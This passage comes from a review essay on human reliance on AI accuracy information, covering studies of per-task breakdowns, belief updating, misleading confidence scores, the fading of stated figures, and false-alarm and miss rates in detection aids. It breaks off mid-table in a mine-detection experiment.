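A breakdown is also more reliable when the mix of cases changes. If four in five of next year's applicants want to be consultants, the model's overall accuracy will drop to 63%, even though the model is the same. A recruiter who still relied on the old figure of 75% would follow the model for every applicant and do worse than she would alone. With the two separate figures, she would be right 75% of the time.

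### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

A breakdown is most needed for general-purpose systems, which people use for many unrelated tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work through three tasks with one simulated AI assistant, with ten questions per task. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel planning questions and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

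People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis put the difference at about 4 points, but the lower figure is probably better because it accounts for some people giving high ratings throughout.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. Participants knew they were using the same assistant and didn't know how much its accuracy varied between tasks, so success at one task was some evidence about the next. This evidence was poor, but participants couldn't have known that without a record for each task.

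Participants were slow to correct a bad starting estimate even though they saw every outcome, which makes the starting estimate matter more. Suppose someone thinks the assistant has a 70% chance of being right, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had already seen nine cases. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, one wrong answer should lower her estimate to 63% (6.3 right out of 10). Participants moved only about half as far as the rule required, which would leave her at about 66%.

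The true rate of learning may be somewhat higher. To measure how firmly people held their beliefs, the researchers asked them in advance what they would think if the next answer turned out to be right or wrong. People may answer such hypothetical questions carelessly, and random errors in a benchmark based on those answers would make their learning look slower than it was.

A record for each task could help most when someone changes tasks, because they would have it before the first question. Biswas and colleagues suggest reliability indicators for each domain and running histories such as "8/10 factual responses verified this session", but tested neither. They found that people handed over more questions to the assistant when they thought it was more accurate. A record that corrected people's beliefs might therefore change their behavior too, although the confidence scores in Rechkemmer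 and Yin's experiment changed only beliefs.

### A figure for similar cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested a way to choose the categories automatically. They trained a model to predict from census data whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and it was 80% accurate on held-out data. They then replaced each person's income label in the training data with a label recording whether the model had been right about that person.

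Next, they trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict the new labels. A decision tree sorts cases into small groups through a series of simple questions, such as ones about a person's age, then education, then working hours. For each group, the researchers calculated how often the original model had been right. Participants saw this figure beside each prediction as the AI's "accuracy for similar individuals".

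The tree could tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time, even after the researchers had balanced the data to contain equal numbers of each. This may be because the tree learned from the model's training data, on which the model was 90% accurate. A model's mistakes on examples it has already seen may not resemble its mistakes on new ones, so held-out data would be safer.

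In the experiment, 272 people each judged the incomes of 40 individuals after ten practice cases. The table shows how they did.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No help | 78.0% |
| The model's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, with the model's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction, with a confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, with overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

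Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. This doesn't show that a breakdown works better than an overall figure, because the group that saw accuracy for similar individuals scored just 1.9 points higher than the group that saw only the overall accuracy. With about 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference.

The experiment is more informative about the effect of a misleading figure. The model was wrong about eight of the 40 individuals. Behzad and colleagues had picked the cases so that the accuracy for similar individuals was below 80% for four of these errors, a useful warning, and above 80% for the other four. They selected for confidence scores in the same way. The next table shows how each kind of information changed the odds that participants followed the model, compared with people who saw only its predictions.

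| Information added to the prediction | Model right | Model wrong, figure low | Model wrong, figure high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | × 1.3 | × 1.4 (not significant) | × 1.3 (not significant) |
| Confidence score | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | × 2.2 | × 0.55 | × 1.9 |

If someone who sees only the predictions would follow wrong ones 75% of the time, she would follow them about 62% of the time when also shown a low accuracy for similar individuals, and about 85% of the time when shown a high one. The misleading high figures thus did roughly as much harm as the low ones did good. Across all eight of the model's errors, people who saw these figures followed the model about as often as people who saw none. They gained mainly by following it more often when it was right.

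That balance depends on the researchers' choice to make the figure misleading for exactly half of the errors. A better tree would give useful warnings more often. Behzad and colleagues also suggest that accuracy for similar individuals misled people a little less than confidence scores did, but the difference was not significant.

Everyone in the experiment learned after each decision whether their answer had been right. Since there were only two possible answers, this also revealed whether the model had been right. The experiment therefore tested what a case-level figure adds to outcome feedback, and can't show whether such a figure could replace that feedback.

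### Describing where a model fails

Developers who know that a model is weak in some area can tell its users. Fixing the weakness instead can require a lot of new data and cause new failures elsewhere. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested descriptions of weaknesses with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images and identifying birds.

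Everyone labeled 30 cases. Some people worked alone, and others saw a simulated system's predictions and read that it was 90% accurate. A third group also saw a description, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", beside each of the ten cases from two categories where the system was weak. For the reviews, these categories were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. The system was right about 19 of the 20 other cases, two of the five cases in one weak category and one of the five in the other.

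On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the descriptions did better than people who worked alone. They did no better on the satellite images, which people could already label correctly about 90% of the time. But they didn't score significantly higher overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the same predictions and only the 90% figure. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

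The descriptions clearly helped with one category, red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, which the system often confused. People who saw the system's predictions without descriptions did worse on these birds than people who had no help, and the descriptions prevented this. Participants could evidently tell the woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look for themselves.

For the fake reviews, the descriptions made no detectable difference in either weak category. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants didn't know what to do once they learned that the system was probably wrong. They could have reversed its answer. A review is either real or fake, so if the system is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Following the system on ordinary reviews and reversing it on the ten in the weak categories would have scored 26 out of 30, compared with 22 for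 always following it. Participants seem instead to have taken the description as a reason to use their own judgment, which was little better than guessing. Few real systems are this reliably wrong, since a developer who noticed would reverse the answers before anyone saw them.

Cabrera and colleagues also think that the descriptions made people rely more on the system for the 20 ordinary cases. That would be sensible, because a user who knows where the errors are concentrated has more reason to trust the system on other cases. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers report no significant difference on the ordinary cases between the two groups with predictions, although both did better than people working alone.

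### Teaching people to recognize weak spots

In these experiments, the computer decided which category each case belonged to. Users who have only read a list of weaknesses have to categorize cases themselves. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that searches for groups of cases in which people rely on a system too much or too little. A language model then describes each group in words, and users learn the resulting rules in a training session.

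When people looked for traffic lights in unclear road images with an AI system's help, those who had received the training were 5.2% more accurate than those who hadn't. But the training had no effect when people answered exam questions with help from a language model. Recommending on each question whether to use or ignore the model made people's results worse.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the training had failed for the language model. They proposed two measures of whether a weakness is worth teaching:

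- Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group.
- The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

The recruiter's model makes 50 errors on 100 analysts and 100 consultants, and 45 of those errors are about consultants. The coverage of "consultants" is therefore 90% (45 of the 50 errors), and the error ratio is 0.82 (45 wrong predictions about consultants to 55 right ones). This weakness is ideal to teach because one short rule accounts for nearly all the errors.

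A real model's errors may not be concentrated in a few types of case. Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of cases in which a model is wrong at least one time in three. In a set of school math problems sorted by the skill they required, they found five such groups for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, and these contained 38% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, they found only one, which contained 11%, so a warning about that group would have missed nearly nine in ten of its errors. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But if errors become more scattered as models improve, a list of weak areas will cover a smaller share of them.

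Someone also has to find the weak areas. Stringham and colleagues tested whether software could rediscover weak areas they already knew about, and scored how well its descriptions matched from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). The method from Mozannar and colleagues never averaged more than 3.25. A simpler method, which gave a language model the wrong answers and asked it what they had in common, often came closer to 4. Inaccurate descriptions could therefore be one reason the training failed.

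Another possible reason is that Mozannar and colleagues measured success by the accuracy of people's final answers. Someone may learn that a model is bad at statistics and still have no better answer of her own. Stringham and colleagues repeated the training with 20 people but asked only whether they would use the model for each question. After training, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its failures.

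This evidence is encouraging but weak, because participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the training, there was no untrained comparison group, and the researchers recruited doctoral students in their own field and the students' friends. The results also varied widely by topic. People's accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A display that classifies each case for the user would avoid this mistake.

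A warning that doesn't identify any type of case gives people even less information. In the skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, people warned about the effects of blurring or rotating an image rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples. This made their ratings better or worse calibrated on some measures of the system's performance. But they mostly did not differ significantly from people who had seen examples without the warning. Differences in trust in the system as a whole disappeared once the researchers controlled for people's characteristics, including their general willingness to trust AI.

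Participants couldn't tell which of their 15 lesions the warning applied to. They saw a single fixed image of each lesion, so they couldn't blur the image to see whether the assessment changed. Every group also saw a score for how closely each image resembled the system's training images. This information about individual cases might have helped, but the experiment can't show whether it did because every group had it.

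### Choosing the categories

For language models, the obvious categories are not always the right ones. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a model for making decisions in European languages, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on 11 sets of test questions. The average gap between the two was more than twice as large when the researchers measured each set separately as when they pooled all the answers. The model was overconfident on some sets and underconfident on others, so these errors cancelled out in the pooled figure.

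The gap depended mostly on the task. It also differed between languages, but largely because the researchers had tested them with different mixes of tasks. If most of the Danish questions had been about grammar, for example, a track record for Danish could mislead someone with a Danish question about something else. The paper recommends a fresh check for each new task and a lighter one for a new language on a familiar task.

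Categories can also be based on how a model reaches its answers. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) grouped answers by features of the model's written reasoning and corrected the confidence scores separately within each group. On all four sets of questions, this made the scores more accurate for individual topics than a single overall correction did, even though the method did not use topic. It often worked about as well as correcting for topic directly. Software can use categories like these to calculate a figure for each answer, but few users could learn to recognize them.

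The more categories a record has, the more likely it is that some will look weak by chance. Suppose a model is 75% accurate on each of ten types of applicant, and the record covers 20 applicants of each type. The chance that it gets 12 or fewer right for any given type is about 10%, but the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is about 66%. A recruiter who is right 70% of the time would then see an accuracy of 60% or less for that type and overrule the model when she should follow it.

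One remedy is to pull each figure towards the overall average, more strongly when there are fewer cases. The vendor might add 40 imaginary cases to each type and count 30 of them as right. A score of 12 out of 20 then becomes 42 out of 60, or 70%, so the recruiter no longer has a reason to prefer her own judgment. A true weakness still shows up once there is enough evidence, because 110 right out of 200 becomes 140 out of 240, or 58%. However, a real weakness on a rare type of case would take longer to appear.

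### When the figure for a case is wrong

A figure for one type of case can be wrong because it comes from too few cases or predates a change to the system. Researchers have not yet tested wrong track records of this kind, but they have deliberately given people wrong confidence scores, which also describe particular cases.

In the logic-puzzle experiment in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, people could change their answers after seeing those of a simulated AI system, which was right half the time and labeled its confidence as high, medium or low. On eight of the 20 puzzles, the label was high when the system was right and low when it was wrong. On seven others, the labels were reversed. Seeing the system's answers raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with accurate labels, but by only 2 points on those with reversed labels.

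The paper reports people's mistakes as odds, converted here to percentages. When people were wrong and the system was right, they failed to correct their answer about 35% of the time if the system's confidence was high and about 86% of the time if it was low. When people were right and the system was wrong, they ended up with a wrong answer about 12% of the time if its confidence was low and about 32% of the time if it was high. In this experiment, labels that wrongly cast doubt on good advice did more harm than labels that made bad advice look reliable.

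These effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Different puzzles had different labels, so puzzle difficulty could explain some of the differences. The good labels were also better than any real track record could be, since even a type of case with 95% accuracy includes some errors.

People might be able to protect themselves if they knew a figure was wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from a simulated system that was always 70% accurate. Its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

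In the first experiment, nobody received feedback, and only about a quarter of the people with a badly calibrated system noticed the problem. In the second, participants read at the start whether their system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During ten practice cases, they also learned whether each of their answers was right, and then they saw their own accuracy and the system's. About three quarters of those with a badly calibrated system recognized the problem. The table shows what participants did in the 30 cases that followed, for which neither experiment gave feedback.

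| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted, not informed | Gain in accuracy, not informed | Advice adopted, informed | Gain in accuracy, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without the information, people followed too much of the overconfident system's advice and too little of the underconfident one's. With it, they followed much less of the overconfident system's advice, but their accuracy hardly improved because they rejected more of its correct answers. They also lost trust in its predictions, although these were as accurate as the well-calibrated system's. They could have subtracted about ten points from each confidence score and otherwise used the system as before. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may react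 to an overconfident system as they would to an arrogant colleague.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with a system that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That gap is twice the one participants faced, so anyone who took the example literally would have corrected too far.

If the recruiter learns only that the vendor's figure for consultants is unreliable, she may also lose trust in the model's advice about analysts. The vendor would probably do better to replace the figure with a corrected one than to keep it and add a warning.

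## How long does the effect of a performance display last?

Suppose the recruiter reads in January that the model is 90% accurate, and by June she follows it less closely. She may have forgotten the figure. She may remember it but have seen the model fail several times since, and so give more weight to her own experience. Or the firm may have begun hiring for different jobs, and the model may no longer be 90% accurate on the people who apply.

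A researcher who only counts how often she follows the model can't tell these explanations apart, but they call for different responses. If she has forgotten the figure, a reminder would help. If her own results have displaced it, repeating it tells her nothing new, and she may be right to disregard it. If the model has got worse, a reminder would do harm, and the vendor needs to test the model again. To find out which is correct, the researcher would have to ask her what the figure was and how accurate she thinks the model is now, and check the model on recent applicants. Most experiments do only one or two of these.

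### Does the figure wear off?

The claim that accuracy information loses its effect unless it is repeated rests mainly on research about slightly different questions, such as how drivers' understanding of a system changes with use. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) followed 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, and didn't decline afterwards. But limitations they had read about and never encountered on the road tended to disappear from their understanding of the system. The researchers recommend periodic reminders.

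This looks like forgetting over a realistic interval, but the drivers may also have concluded that the problem is rare. Someone who reads that the system can lose sight of the car ahead, and then drives about 370 km without seeing it happen, has some reason to think so. An accuracy figure also differs from a warning about a rare fault because it applies to every case, so a user who learns the outcomes keeps testing it.

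Trust can fall when experience contradicts what people have read, even if they remember it. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on automation in cars, found that a description that omitted potential problems raised trust only temporarily. Trust then fell steadily as drivers encountered unexpected limitations.

No researchers appear to have given people an accuracy figure, taken it away and tested them again days or weeks later. The nearest evidence comes from experiments done in a single sitting. Yin and colleagues showed people the model's observed accuracy only once, and it affected their behavior over the next 20 predictions. In the city-photograph experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, people who had learned that their system was overconfident followed it less over the next 30 cases, although they got no more feedback. The effect can therefore last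 for a few dozen decisions. Both results are averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether the effect was shrinking by the end.

In the largest speed-dating experiment, the stated accuracy lost roughly half its influence after people saw the model's results. This was the clearest decline in these experiments, and forgetting can't explain it, because the figure was on the screen beside every prediction. Showing a figure repeatedly also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) describes an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which people kept relying too much on a system while a reliability indicator was always in view.

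### How quickly new results displace a figure

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed three experiments to study how people revise their opinion of a system as results come in. In the experiments, 240 students classified ships with an automated system's help. After each ship, students saw the correct answer and the system's answer, and estimated the chance that the system would be right about the next one.

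One simple account of such learning is the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. With a rate of 0.03, someone who believes a system is 90% accurate and sees it fail lowers that estimate to 87.3%. Each new result reduces the weight of everything before it by 3%, so a figure the person read at the start keeps half its weight after 23 results and about 30% after 40. The latest result always has the same weight under the delta rule, however many came before it, whereas in the pooling calculation for the vendor's 500 test cases each new result matters less as the total grows.

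Strickland and colleagues found that a version with two learning rates fitted most groups best. In it, a person keeps one estimate that changes slowly and another that changes quickly. She normally relies on the slow one, but switches to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something has changed.

In one of the experiments, students read at the start that the system had been 90% accurate in the past. It was 90% accurate for the first 40 ships, got worse for the next 40 and then returned to 90% for the last 80. The table gives the averages that Strickland and colleagues estimated for each group. It also shows how many results it would take, at the slow rate, for the starting estimate to lose half its weight.

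| Accuracy during the bad spell | Starting estimate | Slow learning rate | Results until half the weight is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 0.04 | 17 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.02 | 34 |
| 70% | 77% | 0.01 | 69 |

The last column is very rough because small errors in such low rates change it a lot, but it suggests that the effect of a stated figure lasts for dozens of observed results, not hundreds. The figure probably did raise expectations at first. In the other two experiments, where students read no figure, average starting estimates ranged from 58% to 78%.

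A short run of errors can make someone disregard the stated figure much sooner. Suppose a person has the average values for the group whose system fell to 30%, including a fast rate of 0.31 and a switching threshold of 29 points, and starts at 85%. After one error, her slow estimate is 82% and her fast one is 59%, so she still answers 82%. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 78% and 40%. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so she answers 40%. If the system is then right once, the gap falls below the threshold and she answers 79%. Someone who surveyed her after the second error would conclude that the stated figure had lost its effect, even though most of that effect would return after one correct answer.

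Individuals varied a great deal. In the group whose system's accuracy fell only to 70%, a model with no learning best described 47% of the students for whom one model was clearly the best fit.

### Beliefs that stay where they are

*The Belief Update Gate*, published in August 2026, looks more closely at people who don't revise their estimates. It reanalyses the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, in which people learned after every round whether a simulated assistant had been right. Of the 7,200 estimates they gave after this feedback, 67.3% were identical to the previous one, and 76.4% differed from it by less than five percentage points.

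The original analysis found that people moved their estimates about half as far as Bayes' rule required. That average combines many estimates that didn't move with a smaller number that moved about as far as they should have (95% of the Bayesian amount). Among the estimates that moved, those that started from the same belief ended up about 19 points higher after a right answer than after a wrong one. The 95% figure somewhat overstates how well people updated, because it leaves out every time they failed to react.

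People were more likely to revise an estimate when the result surprised them, and they revised a little less often as a task went on. They changed 36% or 37% of their estimates in each of the first three rounds, and between 29% and 33% in later rounds. Some of this decline is reasonable. If someone holds a belief of 70% as firmly as if she had seen nine cases, one right answer should raise it to 73%. If she still believes 70% after nine more cases, the next right answer should raise it by only 1.6 points. If she rounds to the nearest five, she would report the first change but not the second.

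Rounding also makes it hard to say how many people really failed to learn. Someone may repeat an answer because they changed their mind only slightly, or because repeating it takes less effort than giving a new one. But the people whose estimates never changed in all 30 rounds had room to improve. They began each task roughly 30 points from the truth, about as far as everyone else, and were still that far away at the end, while the others had narrowed the gap to 21 points.

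There is less evidence on whether reliance follows belief. Biswas and colleagues found a link between the two, but the reanalysis adds only that people changed their estimates about as often after using the assistant's answer (30%) as after answering for themselves (33%). It doesn't test whether people who change their belief then change how much they rely on the assistant on the next question.

*Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), which reports two of the three ship experiments, comes closer to answering this question. Students accepted the system's advice more often when they thought it was more reliable than their own judgment, as they should. But after a period of low reliability, students' beliefs about the system and how often they accepted its advice diverged. A recruiter might therefore say in a survey that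 her opinion of the model has recovered but still not use it as she did before, or return to her earlier use while her opinion remains low.

### Systems that get better or worse

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people judge whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which was difficult because the split was 51 to 49. The 80 people in the analysis worked through six blocks of 50 images with an automated aid. They could change their answer after seeing the aid's recommendation, but were never told the correct answers. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for half of them, and fell from 100% to 50% for the others.

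Trust didn't change detectably in either group. The switch fraction rose by about two points per block as the aid improved and fell by about three points per block as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

The switch fraction can rise with the aid's accuracy even if nobody notices that the accuracy has changed, so a rise doesn't show that people responded to the change without being aware of it. Suppose a person is right about 70% of the images and her errors are independent of the aid's. When the aid is right half the time, it is right in only 30% of their disagreements, and when it is always right, it is right in all of them. If she accepts 34% of correct opposing advice and 20% of wrong advice, the averages in the datasets that Berger and colleagues examined, her switch fraction will rise from 24% to 34% without any change in her view of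 the aid. Holland and colleagues observed a similar rise, about ten points over five steps.

Holland and colleagues suspected that feedback would help people adjust. The next year, Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people a similar task and showed them the correct answer after each of 300 images. Trust still didn't follow reliability. People whose aid started out perfect trusted it more throughout than the other group trusted theirs, even though by the last block their aid was no better than chance and the other group's had become perfect.

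The result is striking, and Holland and Neyedli interpret it as complacency. But the reported statistics seem to treat each person's six blocks as if they came from different people. That makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is, and could have hidden a change over time. People's scores rose and fell with the aid's accuracy, but this doesn't show that they adjusted their reliance, because anyone who agrees with an aid at a constant rate will score better when the aid is more accurate.

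Sudden changes may be easier to notice than gradual ones. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses chess experiments by Chong and colleagues in which 100 people made 30 decisions with advice from an AI system. After the twentieth decision, the system's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

In the group whose system got worse, people were right 70% of the time in the ten decisions before the change and 21% in the five after it. That second figure is close to what they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. In the last five decisions, their accuracy rose to 33%. The answers they gave before seeing any advice showed no comparable drop, so the advice caused the decline, not harder positions.

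Of the 48 people in this group whose earlier scores were high enough to compare, only four recovered to at least 90% of their earlier level. This is too strict a measure of learning, because the earlier scores included the help of a good adviser. A person who stopped following the system's advice as soon as it failed would have dropped to her own unaided level, which might be well below 70%. The partial recovery within ten decisions is better evidence that people were adapting, but there was no time to see how far they would get.

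The effect of poor performance can also last after the fault is fixed. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students who had experienced low reliability still gave lower estimates once the system was working well again. Holland and colleagues describe an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust fell even among people whose aid improved steadily from 50% to 100%.

### A week of driving

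Laboratory experiments last for a session, but in *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) followed people for longer and in their own work. They gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings for each hour. Drivers used it on seven days within two weeks. Some saw only an average estimate, while others also saw a range from pessimistic to optimistic, which showed how uncertain the estimate was.

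Before anyone had driven with the tool, the drivers who saw ranges trusted it more than those who saw only averages (4.2 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). During the week, the gap was smaller and no longer significant (3.5 against 3.2). At the end, both groups scored about 3.5 on a different set of questions.

These numbers are weak evidence that the effect lasted a day or so. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and dropout differed between the designs, so the later averages describe only the drivers who stayed. The statistical model that best fitted the daily ratings also included no change in the display's effect from day to day. If the effect did fade, forgetting is an unlikely reason, because drivers kept seeing the ranges in every schedule.

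Drivers' earnings had a clearer influence. They trusted the tool more on days when they thought they had earned at least as much as it estimated. In the researchers' model, the difference was about 0.4 points on the first day and almost nothing by the fourth. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said the first day or two had affected how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the study. These findings, and the early levelling-off among Beggiato and colleagues' drivers, are a reason to give people an accuracy figure before they start, while their opinion of the system is still forming.

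Two other designs may affect how long people keep using a tool. Drivers who saw daily totals, or ranges with more cautious wording, relied on the tool more than drivers who saw only the averages, though they didn't report trusting it more. But Chen, Sadeh and colleagues counted drivers as no longer relying on the tool if they didn't complete the next day's survey, so the difference may reflect who stayed in the study more than who followed the schedule.

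### When to repeat a figure and when to replace it

Nobody has established how often an accuracy figure needs repeating. Reminders make most sense when people rarely learn outcomes, because they have few results of their own to go on if they forget the figure. When people do see outcomes, the vendor's original figure becomes less relevant over time, and a summary of recent cases would be more useful. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* proposes predicting whether a person will rely on the AI and using that prediction to decide when to show information about the AI's confidence. The same approach could apply to an accuracy figure, which people may stop noticing if it is always on the screen.

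Replacing a figure is more urgent than repeating it if the system has changed. Suppose the recruiter is right 70% of the time and believes the model is 90% accurate, but an update has lowered its accuracy to 50%. If she sees every outcome and learns at a rate of 0.03, she will rate the model below herself after about 23 applicants. If she follows it until then, she will make four or five more errors than she would have made on her own. A new figure on the day of the update could prevent most of these extra errors, if she believed it.

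Often nobody announces a change in a model's accuracy, so someone has to check for it. If the model still has the 90% accuracy the vendor stated, it will get 15 or fewer right in a batch of 20 about 4% of the time. If its accuracy has dropped to 70%, that will happen about 76% of the time. A personnel department could therefore have the model tested again whenever it gets 15 or fewer right. This check would miss most smaller declines, since a model whose accuracy had fallen to 80% would score that low in only 37% of batches. Where outcomes arrive late or never, the department can still ask for a new test when the vendor updates the model or the mix of applicants shifts, because it can notice either change without knowing who turned out well.

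After a model is repaired, users need a new accuracy figure too, because those who used it while it was failing are likely to go on underrating it. The figure should be based on cases since the repair and include their dates. Otherwise, a recruiter who remembers seeing an accuracy of 90% just before the model began to fail has little reason to believe the same number again.

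## What do trained operators and clinicians do with reliability information?

Most of the people in the experiments described so far were new to the task and had little to lose. A radiologist has years of training, reads thousands of images and may have to defend a missed tumor in court. She knows her own work well, so she might make better use of an accuracy figure than a student judging speed dates, or she might give it less attention. Engineers and psychologists studied this question before machine learning became common, when the systems were alarms, sonar and targeting aids. They usually call the accuracy figure an aid's "reliability".

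### True and false reliability figures

Much of the older research is military. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied an aid for telling friend from foe. In its review of the field, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) reports that operators who knew nothing about an aid's reliability formed unrealistic expectations of it, while those who had a reliability figure came closer to the right amount of trust and reliance.

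However, people who are told an aid's true accuracy can still underestimate it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which participants ran a simulated warehouse with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Participants read that the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. Those who read 60% or 75% then underestimated its reliability, while those who read 90% came closer to the true figure.

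The exaggerated figure worked only because it offset a tendency to underrate the aid. Zhang and colleagues think people may underrate it because they expect automation to be perfect and so judge each error harshly. Exaggerating on purpose would be risky for a vendor. In a simulated X-ray task by Pop and colleagues, an aid was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable at first, then 80% reliable for everyone. People with high expectations reacted more strongly to changes in its performance.

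A more accurate opinion of an aid may not improve people's work either. Merritt and colleagues, whose experiment Zhang and colleagues also describe, found no evidence that people who adjusted their opinion of an aid as its reliability changed did the task better or caught more of its failures.

### False alarms and misses

Many of these aids look for something rare, such as a mine or a tumor. They can raise an alarm when nothing is there (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when something is (a miss). A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the errors are of each kind.

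Suppose a detector checks 1,000 scans, ten of which show a tumor. It correctly classifies 90% of the scans with tumors and 90% of those without, so its accuracy is 90%.

| | Tumor | No tumor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |

Only nine of the 108 alarms are right, so about 92% are wrong. But of the 892 scans that raise no alarm, the detector is wrong about only one. A detector that never raised an alarm would be useless, even though it would be 99% accurate.

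A vendor could report several figures from this table that are easy to confuse. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy scans that set off an alarm (99 of 990, or 10%). The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are wrong (92%). The false omission rate is the share of "all clear" results that are wrong (0.1%). A doctor looking at an alarm needs the false discovery rate, and she could make a serious mistake if she read the 10% as the chance that this alarm is false.

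In breast screening, an AI system's positive results are much less reliable than its negative ones. In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, the false discovery rates plotted for invasive cancers lie between 60% and 100%, and the false omission rates are below 0.7%. The balance between false positives and false negatives also depends on how suspicious an image must look before the system flags it. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review covering 447,676 mammography examinations, found that raising this threshold reduced false positives from about 72% to 11% but increased false negatives from 0.02% to 0.12%.

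Clinicians seem to know that a single overall score isn't enough to judge an AI system. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they asked for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the system detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). One said that a model with a good overall score could still have the wrong balance between the two for a particular question.

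Working out the chance that a result is right from such figures also requires knowing how common the disease is. A primary care doctor interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* had heard at a briefing that an X-ray tool's sensitivity was high, and was reassured that a "normal" result was therefore probably normal. That inference is sound if disease is rare. If half the patients were ill, one in ten of our 90% detector's "all clear" results would be wrong.

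Operators can also respond differently to alarms and to their absence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance, in the narrow sense of assuming all is well when there is no alarm. The two are partly independent. For example, a doctor who knew the rates in the table would check every alarm herself but seldom question an "all clear".

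### The mine-detection experiment

Knocton and colleagues tested what happens when people learn a computer aid's false-alarm rate. They asked 70 people from a university, all new to the task, to find mines in sonar images, half of which contained a mine. The aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. Everyone used it at two settings, both correct on about 83 of every 100 images.

| Setting | Mines found | False alarms | Alarms that were right | "No mine" results that were right |
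|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 79% | 88% |

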